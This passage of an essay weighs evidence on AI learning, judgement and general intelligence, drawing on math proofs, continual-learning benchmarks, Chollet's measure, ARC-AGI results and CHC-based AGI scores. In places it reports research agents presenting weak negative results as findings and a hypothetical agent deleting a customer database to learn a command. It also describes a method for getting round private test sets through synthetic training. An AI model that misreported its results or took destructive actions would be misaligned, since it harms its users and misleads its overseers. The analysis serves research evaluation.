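Every AI system holds encoded knowledge, but so does a doctor on the first day of work. The opening premise separates machines from people only if it means that AI systems can only retrieve what they hold. A recent mathematical proof is strong evidence against that. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written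 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Block said that if his machine made a clever pun, its programmers had already thought of that pun in that very conversation. By contrast, nobody could have put this proof into Claude's training data, because nobody had it. Claude presumably combined techniques that mathematicians already knew, but mathematicians do that too.

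Other mathematical results are less clear evidence of novelty. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?"), an opinion piece written before the Riemann proof, Gebru and Bender argued that recent AI results in mathematics had turned out less novel than they looked once experts examined them. That may be true of some of those results, but it is hard to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove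 for 167 years.

The Riemann proof doesn't show that the mathematician was unnecessary. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) think this is the usual pattern and argue that the human contribution "relocates" as systems learn more, mostly to places researchers' instruments don't record.

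### Learning on the job

Encoded knowledge is incomplete, and the qualification problem gives a good reason to expect it to stay that way. But human knowledge is incomplete too. Pilots and surgeons meet cases their training didn't cover, and nobody concludes that a different kind of being must supervise them. A better reason for treating AI differently would be that people fill the gaps faster on the job than AI does.

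Researchers call the corresponding ability in machines continual learning, which means improving with experience while keeping earlier knowledge that is still useful. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this from the ability a system starts with. In one of their tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, and scores better the fewer searches it uses. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A system that works this out early can answer later questions quickly. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

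They run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. The score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

A system that averages 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, where the maximum is 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.6, or 25 per cent. The best result across the six kinds of task was 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view. Special memory software mostly did worse. One system that kept a playbook of lessons cost the most to run and gained 8.6 per cent. Systems often kept wrong beliefs they formed early, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

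A newer test, the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), uses 120 series of professional assignments. Each series has five levels, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The best of the 17 configurations, Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt. These figures don't measure learning alone, since a system may also fail a level because the assignment is hard. The researchers also kept every model's weights fixed, so any lasting improvement had to come through the harness, the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The low scores are therefore evidence about current products, and a system that could safely update its own weights might do much better.

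### Recognising an unforeseen case

Some unforeseen cases need very little judgement. A lift that detects a fault it can't identify can stop and sound an alarm. An AI system could likewise decline to answer, or ask someone, whenever it meets a case it can't handle. People would then deal only with the cases it passed on. But this depends on the system recognising those cases, because its supervisors can't list them in advance.

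*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such a list would be to write. The paper opens with the Riemann and Navier–Stokes work, then tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. A supervisor who had just watched one of these models do advanced mathematics would probably not think to check its answers to such easy questions.

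A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25 per cent confidence each time will average 0.1875.

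Five of the 15 models did worse than that honest guesser. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105, which was achieved with internet access and a minute per question. A single tester can't represent people in general, and the models date from early 2026 or before. Still, the results count against any claim that machines can't recognise the limits of their knowledge, since some did so about as well as this person, though others were badly overconfident.

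When developers reward only correct answers, a model does best by guessing whenever it doesn't know the answer. Beam's developers instead trained it to abstain from factual questions it couldn't answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), confident errors fell as this training went on, while accuracy on questions classed as known stayed about the same. Buyers would have trouble telling the two kinds of model apart, though. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model with 85 per cent accuracy might decline 5 per cent of questions or 40 per cent, and that current leaderboards don't show which.

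In all these tests, the system receives a question, which prompts it to consider how sure it is. An agent that keeps using the old price format after a database has changed may get no such prompt. It has to notice the change itself, and Asawa and colleagues found that systems were poor at giving up their first impressions. Even a well-calibrated system would need someone to call on when it abstained, unless stopping was always safe. Better calibration would reduce the supervision this argument supports, but not eliminate it.

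### Tasks without an answer key

The claim that only humans can supply judgement is the hardest to test, since judgement matters most where there is no agreed way to assess the answer. The essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Writing a proof in Lean is about as verifiable as a task can be. The checker rejects any wrong step, and the system can try again as often as its budget allows.

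Their evidence includes an experiment that all three helped run. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The unpublished papers' authors then marked the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents handled all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent.

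Two papers make a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or its software was to blame. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. This suggests that judgement wasn't missing altogether, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and didn't change course.

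METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

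In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, because verifiability is a matter of degree and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He concedes that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's comparison over a year fits his view, though it can't show how long the trend will last. Current systems can already complete some open-ended tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, after losing track of where some login details were.

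The word "only" therefore makes the fourth premise too strong as a permanent claim about machines. As of late 2026, there is reasonable support for a weaker claim, that experienced people still judge better than AI agents on long, open-ended research. This justifies human involvement in such research for now, but it doesn't extend to every unforeseen case or to every human. The people who turned down the agents' papers had spent months on the same two questions, and someone approving an agent's decisions without that background would have had much less to add.

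## Intelligence as efficient learning

A system with enough encoded knowledge can do a task well without learning anything from it, so a high score doesn't show how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) built his definition around this problem. He argued that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they want by writing in knowledge of the task or adding training data, without necessarily making the system any better at handling something new.

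With unlimited examples, a program hardly smarter than Block's machine could master any video game by copying the action stored for the most similar past situation. OpenAI Five is a real example of skill gained through massive amounts of practice. It beat top players of the game Dota 2 after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

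Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could not learn anything else. This distinction gives Chollet an answer to Hofstadter's complaint that people change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Chollet says that the engineers who built the chess program showed intelligence, and that the program is only the product of their work.

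### Levels of generalization

Generalization means performing well on cases that differ from those a system was built for or trained on, and Chollet grades it by how different the cases are. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalize at all, because its method already covers every position. An image classifier that has seen thousands of cats and dogs and correctly labels a new photograph shows local generalization, or robustness. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers situations within a wide field that the makers couldn't have foreseen, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with those the system has encountered. In 2019 the only examples Chollet knew of were humans and possibly some other animals.

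The developers' knowledge also matters, since a program might label unfamiliar photographs correctly only because an engineer had looked at similar ones and written the right rules. Chollet's stricter standard is developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. A system would need this ability in the unforeseen cases that people cite as a reason for human involvement.

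### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. In symbols:

I = average, over every task T in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ [ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- I is the system's intelligence over the chosen scope of tasks.
- ω (omega) is the value that somebody places on reaching the required skill at T.
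- θ (theta) is that required level of skill.
- C is a curriculum, the series of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to θ.
- p(C) is the probability of that curriculum, so a system that only sometimes reaches θ loses part of its score.
- GD is generalization difficulty, a number from 0 to 1.
- P stands for priors, the share of the shortest solution to T that the system's starting state already supplies.
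- E is experience, the relevant information in training that is new to the system, added up step by step and divided by the length of the shortest solution.

Chollet measures all this information by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Legg and Hutter do. Generalization difficulty (GD) compares the simplest program that performs perfectly in training with the program that the final test requires. Chollet describes GD as the share of the second program that the first explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained, which fits the name.

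In his example, a system learns from two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Preparing for an uncertain future can therefore mean storing information that seemed useless during training.

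The heart of the formula is a ratio, which is easy to work through with made-up units. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 50, and both start with priors of 10. One needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 990. Their scores are:

50 / (10 + 90) = 0.5

50 / (10 + 990) = 0.05

The two systems would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the first is ten times as intelligent. The slower system's developers couldn't close the gap by building in what it now learns, because the measure adds priors and experience together. A system that held the complete solution from the start would score zero, because Chollet measures difficulty relative to what the system already has, and no difficulty would remain.

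As with Legg and Hutter's score, nobody can calculate I exactly, and someone has to choose the scope and the values of ω. Chollet says this choice is subjective. He prefers tasks that matter to people and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. Like LeCun, he considers human intelligence specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

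The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, uses the definition to set a threshold for AGI. Its *ARC-AGI Series* page describes AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". The page calls the automation of most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because developers can build a system that is skilled at work, as they can at chess, without making it learn efficiently. That is a good reason to distinguish intelligence from the ability to automate work, though an employer deciding whether to use a system may not care how it acquired its skill.

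### From coloured grids to games

Chollet published the first ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, alongside the definition. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task a red shape slides until it touches a blue one, and in another a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle. Every task has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

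The tasks assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and affect each other by contact, and that some things act to reach goals. It also includes counting small quantities and basic geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. The tasks exclude language and learned symbols, even arrows. Chollet conceded that nobody knows exactly which priors people are born with, or how well the test captures them.

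ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in a task. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people took an average of about 30 seconds to solve a version 1 task and 300 seconds to solve a version 2 task.

Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no instructions and has to discover what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public ones won't help much.

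The foundation recorded 486 members of the public playing candidate games for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even). *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another system for playing the games, gives the official scoring rule:

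level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If people needed 10 actions and the AI took 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. The foundation stops a model after five times the human baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4 per cent.

A score of 100 per cent is well above what an average person would get, because the baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it and squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

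### Scores from 2020 to November 2026

Progress on version 1 was slow. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 per cent with a method that kept training the model during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 competition winner scored 24 per cent on version 2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent by itself and 54 per cent with a harness that made it revise its answers repeatedly.

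When version 3 came out, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's leaderboard, shows how quickly that changed:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
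| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Several leading models have now nearly completed version 3, while some smaller ones that do well on version 1 make almost no progress on it. However, the leaderboard doesn't show which harness produced each score, and the scores evidently come from different ones. GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent came from the foundation's own harness, and GPT-6's 99.95 per cent is far above what Astra scored on that harness.

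Training on similar puzzles may also have raised the older scores. In a test described in the *ARC-AGI-3* report, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number-to-colour code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or given the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data. It also explained how a developer could get round a private test set by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, possibly millions of times. Each private puzzle would still be new to the model, but it might closely resemble one the model had trained on.

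### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories when necessary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
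|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at no reasoning effort with its reasoning preserved than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Oddly, it also did better at no effort than at low effort within the Standard harness. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

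With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from machines after machines could finish the games. Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand, which covered object positions, rules and next steps.

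*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found a similar pattern with another agent, SARBLOH. It cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, and on a typical cleared level it used 77 per cent as many actions as people did. The paper argues that perception of the grid limits scores more than planning does. If so, some of the low scores at launch reflected trouble reading a grid of numbers as a picture, which has little to do with learning. The foundation had denied that perception was the obstacle, citing a model that went from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game once it had a suitable harness.

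Astra's result doesn't establish that it beats people on Chollet's full measure. The benchmark measures experience, E, by counting actions, but it doesn't measure priors, P. The designers try to limit priors by making the games unfamiliar. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would still bring more useful knowledge than a member of the public, and the score wouldn't account for that.

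The benchmark also does not count thinking time or money. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. People could therefore come out ahead again if efficiency were measured by a different resource, such as money.

### What counts as the system

In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI had complained that the foundation's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly, with less and less information. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized the history, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI said that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already worked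 this way.

The foundation argues for a common harness on the grounds that everyone should face the same conditions and that a real AGI wouldn't need help designed for the task. It also had evidence that such help can make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at a few of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one variant of a game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it, so the high score partly measured the researchers' understanding of the games.

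That is a strong objection to a harness full of hints, but Astra's Provider Adapter only gives the model a better memory. Chollet's definition helps separate hints from memory. In his formalism, an intelligent system includes its current state and a rule for updating that state after feedback. A harness that discards the model's reasoning removes part of the state, so it tests a different system. Hints about the games are priors, which belong in the denominator.

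Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter seems the better choice for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that scores on the Standard harness rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent.

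TNW concluded that the 99.9 per cent result came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. That distinction matters to developers who buy access to the model and build the rest, but less to ChatGPT users, because OpenAI assembles the system for them. The foundation now says it will report both results with labels, which seems right provided that people quote the labels too.

### A finished test and a moving target

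ARC Prize refused to call Astra an AGI because of the benchmark's limits, and said it had made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system is an AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, so they are not open-ended like the real world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures adaptive efficiency, which is only one part of human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key unknown is how robust that ability is.

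Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his expected date for AGI. Scores on version 3 had risen from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than six months, so he had presumably expected the benchmark to last about a year.

In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The Riemann proof in November makes that claim look too strong, although nobody has measured how efficiently Claude learned what the proof required.

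Critics say the foundation unfairly keeps changing what counts as success. In a forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, one participant predicted that once models solved version 3, Chollet would accuse the companies of gaming it and release version 4. Another replied that the plan had always been to make better tests. After Astra's launch, a Hacker News commenter, intenex, argued that a system is effectively an AGI if it passes the most famous test of progress toward AGI after several harder editions of that test have been released.

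The foundation has a good answer to part of this. Its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which the *ARC-AGI-3* report calls a moving target by definition. The foundation's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, didn't change when Astra passed. Success on a single family of games can't establish a claim about every human skill, though one new kind of task that people learn easily and machines don't would refute it.

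A low score on each new version of ARC-AGI is weak evidence that machines are far behind humans, because the designers look for tasks that machines do badly. The time machines take to catch up is more informative. They took about five years on version 1 and less than six months on version 3, so gaps of this kind are getting harder to find or quicker to close. ARC Prize also invited misunderstanding by calling ARC-AGI the only benchmark that measures progress toward general intelligence.

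The charge could become more serious with the next version. The foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Until now its principle has been "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and it has relied on ordinary members of the public to show that a task was easy. Most of those people couldn't produce a scientific breakthrough or build a better language model. If a system had to do so to count as AGI, the standard really would have risen, from what people can generally learn to what a few of them have achieved.

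### Efficient learning without a supervisor

An efficient learner should need less human help with unfamiliar tasks, so Chollet's definition is more relevant to autonomy than a test of stored knowledge is. Version 3 goes further by making the player discover the objective. But the foundation's standard prompt still told models, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Astra had to work out what winning meant in each game, which it did, but it didn't have to decide whether to play. Chollet states that his formalism doesn't model why a system would pursue its goal.

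Under Chollet's framework, a system can work alone without being intelligent. Chollet separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces and counts only the learner as intelligent. The finished program can handle a long series of situations without further contact with the learner. A company could leave such a program running for years, and it might do serious damage if conditions changed.

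Efficient learning isn't necessarily safe. Chollet treats risk as a separate kind of efficiency and notes that seeking novelty can make learning both faster and more dangerous. In an ARC game, a player can undo a move or restart the level, and a disastrous action counts no more than a harmless one. If an agent finds out what a command does by running it once and deleting a customer database, it has learned very efficiently as measured by the number of actions it took.

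The games are also short, with the median human attempt lasting 7.4 minutes. A good score is therefore little evidence that a system could keep what it learns accurate over months of work, which Asawa and colleagues found difficult for earlier models. If a system could do this, its abilities would keep changing after supervisors had tested it, and the faster it learned, the sooner they would have to test it again.

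## Intelligence as human abilities or as valuable work

Chollet's measure depends on how a system acquired its skills. Most people who ask whether machines have caught up with us care more about how those skills compare with a person's. Psychologists have tested human abilities for more than a century, so one approach is to give machines similar tests. OpenAI's charter instead compares how well machines and people do valuable work. A system can pass either comparison and fail the other, and only the charter requires autonomy.

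### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, g (for general intelligence), affects performance on all of them. Later psychologists thought a single number left out too much. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they have already learned. John Horn added further abilities, and John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test results for a 1993 book.

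The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines their work in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes the theory as having g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Psychologists find these abilities by factor analysis. They give many people many tests and measure how closely the scores on each pair of tests correlate. If people who are good at picturing a rotated shape are also better at mazes than their general level would predict, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory therefore describes how people differ from each other. Machines may differ in other ways, and a machine can be strong in one ability and weak in another even if the two nearly always go together in people.

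### Ten domains and two scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It covers ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI Score", and leaves out physical skills and senses such as touch. A system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

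| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (of 10) | GPT-5 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
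| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition specifies kinds of task and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. Developers therefore can't pass by training a model on the answers, and evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders need to use judgement, so two of them could score the same model differently.

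GPT-5 has a jagged profile, meaning it is very strong in some areas and very weak in others. It got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

Nobody seems to have published a score for any model released in 2026. In August the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November. The 57 per cent score therefore describes a model from the summer of 2025 and can't support a claim about Astra or its rivals. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year, but this is hard to check without newer scores.

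### How the average decides the verdict

The 57 per cent is the arithmetic mean of the ten scores, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Because GPT-5 scored zero in at least one domain, its overall score would fall from 57 per cent, more than halfway to AGI, to zero if the geometric mean were used.

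Suppose GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 10 for memory storage instead of 0, with everything else unchanged:

arithmetic mean = (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) / 100 = 58%

geometric mean = (0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 49%

One extra point adds 1 percentage point to the arithmetic mean and about 49 to the geometric mean. The choice of mean affects how close a system seems to be to 100 per cent, and which of two systems is closer, but not which systems reach it, since full marks in every domain give 100 per cent on both. A model with 5 out of 10 in every domain would score 50 per cent on both means, which puts it behind the real GPT-5 on the arithmetic mean and far ahead on the geometric one.

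Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to avoid depending on a single rule. Both means belong to a family with one adjustable number, p:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which weak domains lower even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent.

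Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to stop a single zero from making the whole mean zero. The result depends heavily on the number he chose, and would fall to about 8 per cent if that number were a thousand times smaller. He also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no common unit. Several models have since passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and nobody has shown that their memories improved to match.

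The list of domains matters as much as the averaging rule. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had earlier counted long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, though later versions of CHC theory separate them. If they are combined, GPT-5 scores 2 out of 10 for the pair. With nine equally weighted domains, its arithmetic mean is 61 per cent and its geometric mean is about 54 per cent instead of zero.

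The better rule depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Developers often give a model a very long input to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They concede that a system with an overall score of 90 per cent but no memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

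The case of Henry Molaison suggests that neither average works for every purpose. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. A geometric mean would put his general intelligence near zero, which seems wrong. But he couldn't live independently. Similarly, anyone deciding whether to leave a system in charge of something for a month would do better to look at its weakest abilities than at its average.

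### Whether machines have a general factor

For psychologists, general intelligence involves more than having many abilities. Spearman inferred a general factor, g, from the correlation between abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI models by treating them as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

His method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, this combination typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. Across 19 AI models and five benchmarks, it accounted for 90 per cent, so a single number per model captured most of the differences in their scores.

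The pattern seems to have weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies were improving models mainly by making them larger. That share fell to 64 per cent among models released from September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign that models were starting to specialize, with some better at long searches for an answer and others at broad recall.

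The last figure is based on only four models, though, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually much more.

A strong general factor also wouldn't show that any particular model is general. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which is enough to make scores on different benchmarks rise together, as Krakauer notes. If every model had very poor memory, a set of benchmarks that didn't test memory could still produce a very strong factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models and concluded that it was better described as achievement than intelligence. Their distinction resembles the one Chollet makes between skill and the ability to learn.

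Tests designed for people can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure when machines take them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes research that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions.

### Which humans to compare with

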